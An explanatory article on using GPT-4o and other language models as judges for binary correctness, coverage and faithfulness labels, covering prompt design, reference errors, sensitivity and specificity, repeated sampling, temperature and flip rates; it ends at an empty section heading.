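# Using GPT-4o as a judge for binary correctness and coverage labels: repeated sampling, majority voting and judge reliability

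## What an LLM judge does and how its reliability is described

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to label another model's output. The label is often binary, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a report covers a required point, or whether a source text supports a claim. Since 2024, the judge has very often been GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Judges are popular because human raters are slow and expensive, and because ordinary software cannot tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. They are also contested, because a language model can label the same answer differently on two occasions or give it the same wrong label every time. These two faults need different checks, and "reliable" can refer to the absence of either.

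### Why string matching falls short

The simplest automatic scorer is a string matcher, a program that checks whether an answer has the same characters as a reference answer. It works well for multiple choice but becomes unreliable when a model answers in its own words. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", and a strict matcher rejects "the FBI" and "F.B.I." *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of exam questions, lists "NYC" and "Obama" among the right answers that exact matching rejects.

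Loosening the match causes the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) includes an example question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. It tells the judge to accept "sasha and malia obama" and reject "Malia, Sasha, and Susan". A program that only checked for the two correct names would accept both answers.

A string matcher misses more correct answers when the answers don't keep to a strict format. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two freely downloadable models relabelled 1,770 outcomes that a strict matcher had scored, and agreed with it on 96.6% and 95.9% of them. Most of the disagreements were over answers that the matcher could not parse, for instance because the answer line was in bold type. A judge adds little for data like these. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) combines the two methods for its search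 questions by running exact matching first and having the judge grade only the answers that fail. This saves money, but the judge can only raise the score because it never checks answers that the matcher wrongly accepted.

### From MT-Bench to GPT-4o

Researchers had evaluated longer texts with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) considered these metrics useless for open-ended questions and tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace human raters. They wrote a set of 80 two-turn questions called MT-Bench, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick the better of two answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 85% of votes, and humans agreed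 with one another on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

Those numbers did much to make LLM judges credible, but they concern preferences between two answers. The same study found GPT-4 less reliable on correctness. In a small test on ten math questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could often solve the problem when asked separately, but was misled by the answers it was judging. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the problem first and then included its solution in the prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. It has since become normal to give the judge a reference answer when labeling correctness.

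Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that under 1% used LLM judges before 2023, compared with 46% in 2025. By then, the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against human judgments.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and soon became a common default judge. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) gives the typical justification that it was the strongest model available when the experiments ran and that earlier work had reported over 80% agreement with humans. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found judges from OpenAI's GPT family in 36 of 49 studies. Some papers from October and November 2026 still use GPT-4o, although much stronger models exist and other researchers have switched to them. *The Linguistic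 Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), for example, uses Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini-3.6 Flash to judge short answers.

### One answer on its way to a score

*Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) describes a complete judging procedure with GPT-4o. In it, Li, Feng and colleagues train small models to answer questions about images by searching the web. In one example, the dataset supplies a question about the prize money of an athlete in a photograph, along with a reference answer of $100,000. The model under test reads the athlete's bib, identifies him as Matthew Hudson-Smith, looks up the prize and writes a report.

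Next, a script pastes the question, the reference answer and the whole report into a fixed judge prompt. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to look for the answer anywhere in the report and compare it with the reference. Different names, units, number formats and wordings for the same thing are acceptable, so "100,000 US dollars" should pass. GPT-4o must return "yes" if the report contains an answer consistent with the reference, and "no" if the answer is absent or the report contradicts the reference. Its reply has two lines, the verdict and a brief explanation. A short parser extracts the verdict and stores it as the correctness label. The accuracy reported in the paper is the share of questions labelled "yes".

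GPT-4o needs no knowledge of athletics for this. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) states that its judge only decides whether an answer matches the reference, not whether the answer is right. This makes the task easier, but mistakes in the reference lead to wrong labels. If the dataset contains an outdated prize sum, even a perfect judge will mark the up-to-date answer wrong.

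The order of the two lines in the reply also matters. A language model generates text in sequence, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot influence the verdict. The MT-Bench prompts had the judge write the explanation first.

Sometimes the parser finds no readable verdict. Li and colleagues send such replies back to the judge with a reminder of the format. *TrackMem* (2026) scores them as zero, and *GPBam* (2026), a German law exam benchmark, excludes them from the score. The choice can change the result. Suppose a judge returns 60 yes verdicts, 35 no verdicts and 5 unreadable replies for 100 answers. Scoring the unreadable replies as zero gives 60%, excluding them gives 63%, and resubmitting them until they parse gives between 60% and 65%.

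An LLM judge assigns coverage and faithfulness labels in the same way but from different inputs. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, evaluate a chat system that answers residents' questions about data centers from retrieved documents. For coverage, the judge receives a sub-question and a response and returns true or false for whether the response answers the sub-question. For faithfulness, GPT-4o first splits a response into single factual claims and then checks each claim against the retrieved passages. The item, meaning the thing that receives a label, is a sub-question for coverage and a claim for faithfulness. In one response, the system's corporate persona claimed that data centers use "recycled water for cooling". The right label was "unsupported" because the sources did not include this statement, even if some data centers do this.

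### Runs, votes and temperature

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random, which is called sampling. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20% when it reaches the verdict, one call in five will return "no" for the same prompt. When the model writes an explanation before the verdict, the explanation is sampled too, and a different explanation can lead to a different verdict.

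Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the draw. At temperature 1 they stay the same. At 0.5 the split of 80 to 20 becomes roughly 94 to 6, and at 0 the software takes the most likely token. Many researchers choose 0 for judging, including Pačes-Wiles and colleagues. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) also uses 0. This setting makes the judge more repeatable, although hosted models do not always give identical outputs, but it does not make the most likely verdict correct.

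A run is one pass of the judge over all the items, with the prompt, model and settings fixed. A vote is the label that one run gives to one item. Five runs over 200 items yield 1,000 votes, five per item, and a researcher can then keep the label that has more than half of an item's votes.

Agreement among votes measures a judge's consistency only if the votes are all about the same output. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* describes a common practice of sampling 20 answers to a question, labeling each once, and giving the question the majority label. Those labels can differ because the answers differ, so a split among them doesn't show that the judge is inconsistent.

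### Two ways of being wrong

A binary judge can reject a good answer or accept a bad one. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative. In practice "truly" usually means according to careful human raters. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) reports such a check of the model GPT-4.1-mini on 50 answers:

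| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 6 | 1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 1 | 42 |

In the table, the judge and the humans agree on 48 of 50 answers (96%). The judge correctly labels 42 of the 43 incorrect answers, a specificity of about 98%, and 6 of the 7 correct answers, a sensitivity of about 86%. With so few correct answers in the sample, one more mistake on them would have lowered the sensitivity to about 71%. A judge that called every answer incorrect would still have agreed with the humans 86% of the time, with a sensitivity of zero. This is a good reason to report both sensitivity and specificity, as the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) recommends. The judge and the humans each call 7 of the 50 answers correct, so the judge's final score matches the humans' exactly even though two of its labels are wrong.

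A judge's errors do not always cancel out, and two judges that are about equally accurate can bias a score in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but the share of their errors that came from accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between judges.

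### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

Stability is how often a judge gives the same label to the same item when asked again. Validity is how closely its labels match the intended labels, usually those of careful human raters. In the statistics of testing, "reliability" means only consistency, so *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for users of judges, has separate questions for validity and reliability. Agreement with other judges is a third property, and papers can report any of the three using the same statistics, such as percentages or Krippendorff's alpha.

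*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reports all three measures for judges that labelled whether a model's text carried out an instruction. When texts were judged again in reshuffled batches, 426 of 448 kept their label. Each pair of the three judges, which came from different companies, agreed on 1,532 to 1,549 of 1,568 texts. Each judge matched the majority label of three human labellers on 98 or 99 of 100 texts. All of these figures are high, but they come from different sets of texts, so they don't show that the judges agreed with people more often than with themselves.

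In other cases the three do not go together. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B judged the same coding criteria nine times. On about a fifth of them it returned the right label in no more than half of the runs, so repeating the question mostly repeated the mistake. High stability therefore doesn't guarantee validity. Low stability does limit it, because a judge that returns yes for an item 60% of the time will get at least 40% of single votes on that item wrong, whichever label is correct.

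A judge can even be stable because it gives almost every item the same label. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used three OpenAI models to label whether the premises of 90 research questions had held up. GPT-4o chose "still plausible" 78 times and the older GPT-4-turbo 87 times. Both would probably look very consistent on a rerun, but for these labels they had little agreement with GPT-4.1 beyond chance.

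Agreement between judges is the easiest of the three to mistake for accuracy. In the crowdsourced half of the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 on 94% of non-tied votes and with Claude on 95%, but with people on 87%. The 96.5% accuracy that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found also mostly measures agreement between judges. They varied prompts and settings to get 60 versions of their judges, and where at least 90% of these versions agreed, they treated the majority verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and the researchers resolved the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the versions shared would therefore have counted as a correct label.

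## Defining correct, covered and faithful so that a judge can apply them

Two careful people can disagree about whether an answer is "good" without either making a mistake. Researchers therefore define each label with a narrow yes-or-no question and give the judge the material needed to answer it.

| Label | Question for the judge | What the judge sees | One item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the answer agree with the reference answer? | Question, reference answer, answer | One answer |
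| Coverage | Does the output state this required point, or answer this sub-question? | Question, required point, whole output | One point, checked against one output |
| Faithfulness | Does the source text support this claim? | Source text, claim | One claim |

Giving a judge the source text can matter more than the choice of judge model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges at very different prices, with and without the source text that an output had to respect. On one dataset of labelled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 50%) was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that its three retrieved passages didn't answer the question. A judge given only the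 reply found no error in any of three runs. When also given the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

### One answer through all three labels

Suppose a student asks a library's chatbot how long students can borrow a laptop. The chatbot has this source text: "Students can borrow a laptop for seven days with their student card. Late returns cost £5 a day. Most laptops have a webcam." It replies: "You can borrow a laptop for seven days. All our laptops have a webcam."

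For correctness, the reference answer is "seven days", so the label is yes. For coverage, suppose the researcher has listed three points that a helpful reply should contain: the seven days, the student card and the late fee. The reply contains only the first, so its coverage is one in three. For faithfulness, the reply makes two claims. The source supports the seven days but not the claim about webcams, because the source says "most" laptops have one and the reply says "all". One of the two claims is therefore faithful. The webcam claim would be unfaithful even if every laptop did have a webcam, because the source doesn't say so.

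The reply is correct but incomplete, and partly unsupported. Adding the card and the fee would make it complete, but the webcam claim would still be unsupported. Checking coverage doesn't reveal the webcam error because webcams are not on the list, and checking faithfulness doesn't reveal the missing fee because the reply makes no claim about it.

Some prompts combine these questions. The judge prompt in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, asks for a single yes or no based on factual correctness, completeness and relevance. It is hard to say what a judge should return for the library reply under this prompt, and a "no" would not show which of the three criteria the reply had failed to meet.

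### A correctness prompt, part by part

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *xFinder*, printed two prompts that they used to have GPT-4 judge answers to multiple-choice, classification and math questions. The longer one has these parts, in this order:

| Part | Content in paraphrase | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are a careful assistant who evaluates whether responses are correct, thinking step by step | Sets the task |
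| Question | Using the reference answer, decide whether the response correctly answers the user's question | Limits the judgment to correctness and leaves out style |
| Steps | Read the question, find the key points of the reference, compare the response with it, then decide whether the response addresses those points and answers the question correctly | Makes the judge consult the reference before deciding |
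| Order | Give detailed reasoning first, then the verdict | Lets the reasoning influence the verdict |
| Format | Return two named fields, one with the reasoning and one with "Correct" or "Incorrect" | Lets a script find the verdict |
| Inputs | The question, the reference answer and the response | Changes from item to item, while everything above stays fixed |

The shorter prompt asks for the verdict on the first line and a brief explanation below it. GPT-4's verdicts matched the human labels on 84.2% of answers with the shorter prompt and 88.4% with the longer one. The gain was largest on classification questions, from 72.9% to 79.2%. Reasoning before the verdict probably explains some of this, but the longer prompt also adds the steps and the named fields, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning first.

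Even the longer prompt leaves gaps. Its last step combines two tests, whether the response addresses the key points and whether it answers correctly, but a response can pass one and fail the other. The prompt also has no rule for vague answers or refusals.

The rule for unreadable verdicts belongs in the script that reads the replies. The script should read only the verdict field and accept only the two permitted words, because a search for "correct" also matches "incorrect". *GPBam* requires the judge to put its score in a fixed bracketed marker, so the script only has to search for that marker. *AMA-Bench* permits only "yes" or "no" as the reply, which is easy to read but rules out written reasoning. Researchers should decide how to count unreadable verdicts before they see any scores, and report how many there were.

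An explicit "cannot judge" verdict is different because the script can read it. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ran four graders twice on up to 427 answers and found "cannot judge" among their least repeatable outputs. Between 79% and 89% of the answers that received it were correct. Counting these answers as wrong would unfairly lower a model's score, and dropping them would mostly remove correct answers.

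### Vague answers, extra errors and refusals

An answer can be true but less specific than the reference. For the library question, "about a week" is probably close enough to "seven days", but "a few days" is doubtful. Judges tend to be stricter than people with such answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the humans had accepted, some of which were consistent with the facts but underspecified, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which the humans had rejected. As a result, the judge's score was 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the humans.

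A prompt can reduce this problem by stating how specific an answer must be. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), the long-answer prompt tells the judge to check the answers to five sub-questions one at a time, each against its own reference answer, and to require the level of detail that the sub-question and its reference imply.

The judge also needs a rule for extra claims that are wrong. Feng and colleagues penalise an answer for a "material error", which they define as a false statement about the very thing the question asks. By this rule, the webcam claim doesn't make the library reply incorrect, but "seven days, or three for first-year students" would if the library has no such limit. Coverage labels miss extra errors unless the list of points includes them, so *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge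 Evaluations* (2026) allows points marked "avoid" for wrong or off-topic content.

Sometimes a response gives two answers. Yu and colleagues address this in a separate prompt that extracts the final answer. If the later answer corrects the earlier one, the later one counts. If the response wavers between the two, the result is "no valid answer".

How a refusal should count depends on the purpose of the score, because a refusal is neither a correct answer nor a false statement. If the score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, a refusal can count as a no. If it measures how often the model misleads people, refusals need their own category. The choice can affect a study's conclusions. When Feng and colleagues compared ways of adjusting models' stated confidence on a fresh set of questions, the difference was statistically clear only if 32 abstentions counted as failures.

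### When the reference is wrong, incomplete or missing

A judge that follows a wrong reference will produce wrong labels, but GPT-4o often doesn't follow one. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones in four question sets. They gave thirteen judges two answers for each reference, one matching the original and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept only the answer that matches the reference it was given.

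GPT-4o judged answers against the original references almost perfectly. When each reference was replaced with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the same dataset, its accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what a judge would score by rejecting every answer. With plausible replacements, it fell by 8 to 22 points. Across the judges, the worst errors came from rejecting answers that matched the replacement. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, never lost more than 2.8 points.

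A random replacement can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, and a person might also refuse to grade by it. Plausible replacements are closer to real mistakes in a dataset. The fall seems to occur because the replacement conflicts with the judge's own answer to the question, since it nearly disappeared when the two were the same. It was also small for facts that change quickly. GPT-4o may therefore grade by an outdated prize sum but not by a reference with an error in basic science. When the reference is wrong, its labels measure neither agreement with the reference nor truth.

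Prompting helped only in part. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's fall on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Reasoning before the verdict increased the fall to 66.2 points, and sampling several lines of reasoning instead of one gave 65.4. With plausible replacements, both reasoning methods made the fall smaller. Putting reasoning first is sound advice for ordinary references, but it can make a judge more likely to reject a reference that conflicts with what the model learned in training.

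References can also be right but incomplete. Of the 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a binary judge that saw only the list of references wrongly rejected 66, mostly because of gaps in the list, and wrongly accepted 5. The researchers also estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in one well-known dataset are factually correct.

Their solution is to trust a match with the reference, and otherwise to compare the answer with facts from a separate search. The search uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't bias the results towards evidence that supports it. On fresh answers, the average penalty for a correct answer fell from 0.198 with the binary judge to 0.082, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average credit for an incorrect answer rose from 0.027 to 0.073. This is a good trade if correct answers are common, but less so if most answers are wrong.

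If there is no reference, the judge can answer the question first and compare the response with its own answer. This worked well for Zheng and colleagues on a few math problems. But *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that when the judge's own answer is wrong, it becomes a faulty reference, and the judge penalises answers that may be correct.

For some tasks, even a correct reference can make the judge perform worse. Kumar and colleagues found that references helped with questions that have a single answer. For news summaries, giving the judge the article raised its precision (the share of reported errors that are real), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. An article can be summarised well in many ways, and the judge presumably counted some harmless differences from the reference as errors. A list of required points suits such tasks better.

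### Required points and partial coverage

Much of the work on coverage comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 2003, its researchers have defined a "nugget" as a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent in a response. A nugget is "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is welcome but not required.

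In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to apply this method to systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. GPT-4o received the query, the answer and up to ten nuggets at a time. It labelled each nugget as supported, partially supported or not supported, without an explanation. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully supported, so partially supported nuggets count as not supported.

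For 36 queries, GPT-4o and NIST's human assessors labelled the same nuggets in the same answers:

| | Full support | Partial support | Full or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 45.9% |
| Human assessors | 35.6% | 6.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-4o used "partial" nearly three times as often as the humans, so whether it seems stricter or more lenient than they were depends on how the scoring rule treats partial support. GPT-4o is stricter by 8.4 percentage points if partial support counts as no, and more lenient by 3.7 points if it counts as yes.

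The prompt might be part of the cause, since it describes a partial match only as a nugget that the text "partially" captures. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) gives a more usable rule. Full support requires the text to state all essential facts of the nugget explicitly and unambiguously. Support is partial if the text states at least one essential fact but another is missing, ambiguous or hedged with a word like "may". A second version of the paper's prompt drops the partial category and uses a binary label.

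A coverage score also depends on the size of the items it counts. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) split each broad query into sub-questions and assigned every nugget to one of them. A sub-question counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. According to the human assessors, the top system's answers fully supported 39% of the vital nuggets but covered 70% of the sub-questions. A coverage score therefore means little unless the reader knows what counts as an item.

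The judge that year, GPT-4.1, was too lenient. For all 20 systems that the assessors also labelled by hand, it gave a higher score on vital nuggets than they did, by about 9 percentage points on average. A researcher can't assume that a judge will be too strict just because GPT-4o was in 2024.

Coverage alone gives credit for a point that the system made up and happened to get right. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) avoids this by counting a nugget as covered only if the citations support the sentence that mentions it. This is sensible for a final score, but separate labels make it easier to see whether a point was missing or just badly sourced.

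Without a list of points to check, judges tend to rate fluent text as complete. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that favoured long, well-structured outputs that barely addressed the user's question. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, measured a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. They took 450 worked solutions in which human labellers had approved every step, and deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle. Three judges then rated the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 4.

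With 70% of the middle steps removed, solutions still received average ratings of 2.95 from GPT-4.1, 3.29 from DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2.91 from o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The solutions' average reference score was 2.17. GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, using the same rubric but with access to the full solution and a list of the deleted steps. It scored the solutions about 0.8 points lower with this extra information. Humans didn't check the reference scores, so the exact size of the error is uncertain, but the comparison is a good argument for giving the judge a list.

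The study also tested whether judges notice a wrong step, and they did better on smaller items. When the judges saw one altered step and the steps before it, they detected the flaw in 83% to 95% of cases, and they wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of unaltered steps. When they had to search a whole solution, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40% to 55% of the correct ones.

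### Claims that go slightly further than the source

Faithfulness should also be judged one claim at a time, because a long answer can contain both supported and unsupported claims. Each claim should make sense on its own. A judge can't check "It costs £5" without knowing what "it" is, so the claim should read "a late return costs £5 a day".

TREC 2025 uses whole sentences instead. Upadhyay and colleagues define full support as a cited passage that backs all the information in a sentence, and partial support as one that backs some of it. A sentence without a citation automatically gets "no support". Using whole sentences avoids errors in splitting the text, but a "partial" label doesn't show which part of the sentence is unsupported.

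The judge doesn't always need the whole source. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors that it found with the full text. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the researchers numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

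The hardest cases are those like the webcam claim, where an answer repeats a claim from its source but makes it stronger. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, November 2026) reports this problem in a pilot that gave two models three-part questions with reference material. The material covered only some of the parts in 25 of the 30 cases and all three in the other five. Each model answered every case five times.

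A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave each part one of six verdicts. If the material covered the part, the model being tested could answer correctly, answer but add an unsupported claim, or needlessly withhold an answer. If the material didn't cover it, the model could rightly withhold an answer or make an unsupported claim. Refusals on safety or policy grounds had their own verdict, because otherwise a model that refuses often would look careful.

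When the instructions didn't tell them to stay within the material, the models made unsupported claims on 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts. Adding that instruction in one sentence reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but when asked whether bots were allowed, a model answered "no" without qualification.

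Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts each by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28 of the 30 parts. Both disagreements were about answers with an extra claim, so Mohammadi added a verdict for such answers. In the next round, agreement dropped to 18 parts. Five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes, three were clear errors by the judge, and four were borderline.

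The final prompt therefore has explicit rules for borderline cases. Dropping a qualifier or changing "may" to "will" counts as adding a claim, but a paraphrase with the same meaning doesn't. Advice counts as a claim only if it states a fact. A hedged claim still counts as a claim, and an added claim counts even if it is true. In a third round using these rules, the judge agreed with Mohammadi on 20 of 30 parts, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed on 22.

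People and judges easily told "answered" from "not answered", but they struggled to tell "answered" from "answered and slightly strengthened". One person wrote the rubric and did all the labelling, and the samples are small, so the exact agreement figures deserve little weight. The choice of judge did affect the results, however. On the same responses from the models told to stay within the material, the share of covered parts with an added claim rose from 2% and 8% under the first judge to 17% and 19% under the stronger one. Without that instruction, one model had a small lead in overall accuracy under the first judge but not under the second.

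Ready-made metrics may distinguish faithful from unfaithful responses differently. Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, a popular tool that scores the share of a response's statements that the context supports. It scored all 20 test responses below perfect, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. One reason was that it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, although this was the right thing to say when the material lacked the answer.

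### When yes or no is too coarse

A yes/no label loses the most information when the item is large. If a response makes four of five required points, a single "complete or not" label treats it the same as a response that makes none. The simplest solution is to keep the labels binary and make the items smaller. With one label per point, the response scores 80%, and the labels show which point is missing.

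This doesn't work for qualities that are hard to split up, such as how well a response explains a point. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes an alternative in which the judge rates from 0 to 5 how effectively a report addresses each nugget. *AuthTrace* (2026) has the judge check every required claim and then score the whole answer from 0 to 3, also taking irrelevant content into account. A score like this is closer to how a teacher marks an essay, but two answers can get the same score for different reasons.

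Finer scales don't always give better labels. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, a five-point judge ranked answers better than a binary one, scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 93.0% of the time, compared with 89.4%. The two judges' average errors were almost the same, at 0.116 and 0.112. The same study found intermediate verdicts such as "partial" much less repeatable than "correct" or "incorrect". Judges may also use only part of the scale. In *C²-Faith*, they gave most solutions a 3 or 4.

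A yes/no label is therefore a good default for a single fact. A third category for partial matches is worth adding when they are common, provided that the prompt defines it and the researchers decide in advance how to score it. TREC gives partial support half a point when scoring citations but none when scoring nuggets. Researchers who store all three labels can calculate the score both ways without running the judge again.

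## Drawing repeated judgments from GPT-4o

Once the label is defined and the prompt is written, a researcher can send the same items to the judge several times and see how much its votes differ. The votes are comparable only if the setup stays the same between runs, which takes some care because GPT-4o runs on another company's servers.

### Setting up the runs

1. **Use a dated model version.** OpenAI has released GPT-4o under several dated names, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20. The bare name "gpt-4o" is an alias. It points to the August version, according to a list that a user posted in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A paper that only mentions "GPT-4o" leaves its readers guessing.
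2. **Fix the prompt and the temperature.** If a researcher corrects the prompt after the second run, the third run belongs to a new set.
3. **Send each item in a fresh call.** If an earlier verdict is still in the conversation, the model can simply copy it. Some evaluation software also saves replies and reuses them for identical prompts, which makes any judge look perfectly stable, so this feature must be off.
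4. **Save the whole reply.** The verdict alone isn't enough to find out later why two votes differed. The record should include the exact prompt, the settings, the time and the model version.
5. **Count the unreadable verdicts in every run.** An item with one unreadable vote out of five has only four left, which can split two against two.
6. **Choose the number of runs before looking at any votes.** An odd number avoids ties between yes and no. Stopping as soon as the votes agree would make the judge look more stable than it is. It's fine to add runs for split items if the rule for doing so was in place from the start.

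Unreadable verdicts tend to cluster on certain items. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) found that GPT-4o occasionally refused to judge texts with harmful content. The smaller GPT-4o-mini sometimes returned "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". Dropping such votes would remove some of the items the judge handles worst.

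Cost is rarely a good reason to run the judge only once. *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 5,000 GPT-4o calls with prompts of about 1,900 tokens and short replies would cost about $28. At that price, eleven votes on each of 1,000 items would cost about $61.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies

Hosted models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the reply should always be the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini produced different text about a quarter of the time when given identical prompts at temperature 0. The label changes less often than the text, because differently worded explanations can end in the same label.

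The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result, and a language model does an enormous number of additions for every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

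Rounding alone wouldn't make the replies vary, because a machine that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results each time. A common explanation for the variation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, is incomplete according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026).

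A server processes requests in batches, and its software may divide up the sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The batch size depends on how many requests other users are sending, which a researcher cannot see or control. Two identical requests can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities.

Hosted models can also vary because successive requests may go to different hardware, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out. In its example, GPT-4.1's token probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" kept fluctuating over two weeks. A provider may also change the model behind a name without telling anyone. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time, and offers the "seed" and "system_fingerprint" fields to help track such changes. Both are worth saving with each reply.

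These small differences matter most when the model is nearly undecided. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four freely available models on the same prompts while changing the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 99% will almost certainly answer "yes" again, but it may not if the probability is 50.1%. The verdict can also change when two words in the judge's explanation are nearly equally likely.

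### Yes-probability and flip rate

Suppose the reference answer to the library question is "seven days", and a chatbot replies "about a week". Five runs of the judge return yes, yes, no, yes and yes. The flip rate is the share of an item's votes that differ from its most common vote, here 20%.

The yes-probability is the chance that the judge will label an item yes if run again under the same conditions. It can't be observed directly, but four yes votes out of five give a rough estimate of 80%. If the yes-probability is p, the flip rate over very many votes will be p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so it can't exceed 50%. An item with a yes-probability of 80% and one with 20% therefore both have a long-run flip rate of 20%.

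With only a few votes per item, a judge tends to look more stable than it is. An item with an 80% chance of a yes vote will get five identical votes about a third of the time. An item with a 50% chance has a long-run flip rate of 50%, but the rate measured over five votes averages 31% and can't exceed 40%. A flip rate from five runs is therefore not directly comparable with one from fifty.

The yes-probability also depends on the temperature. If a judge outputs only a verdict, and that verdict is yes in 80% of runs at temperature 1, its flip rate will fall from 20% to about zero at temperature 0. The item is just as doubtful, but the votes no longer show it, so runs at temperature 1 are better for finding doubtful items. Runs meant to measure how repeatable a published score is should use the same temperature as that score.

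### Identical repeats and varied repeats

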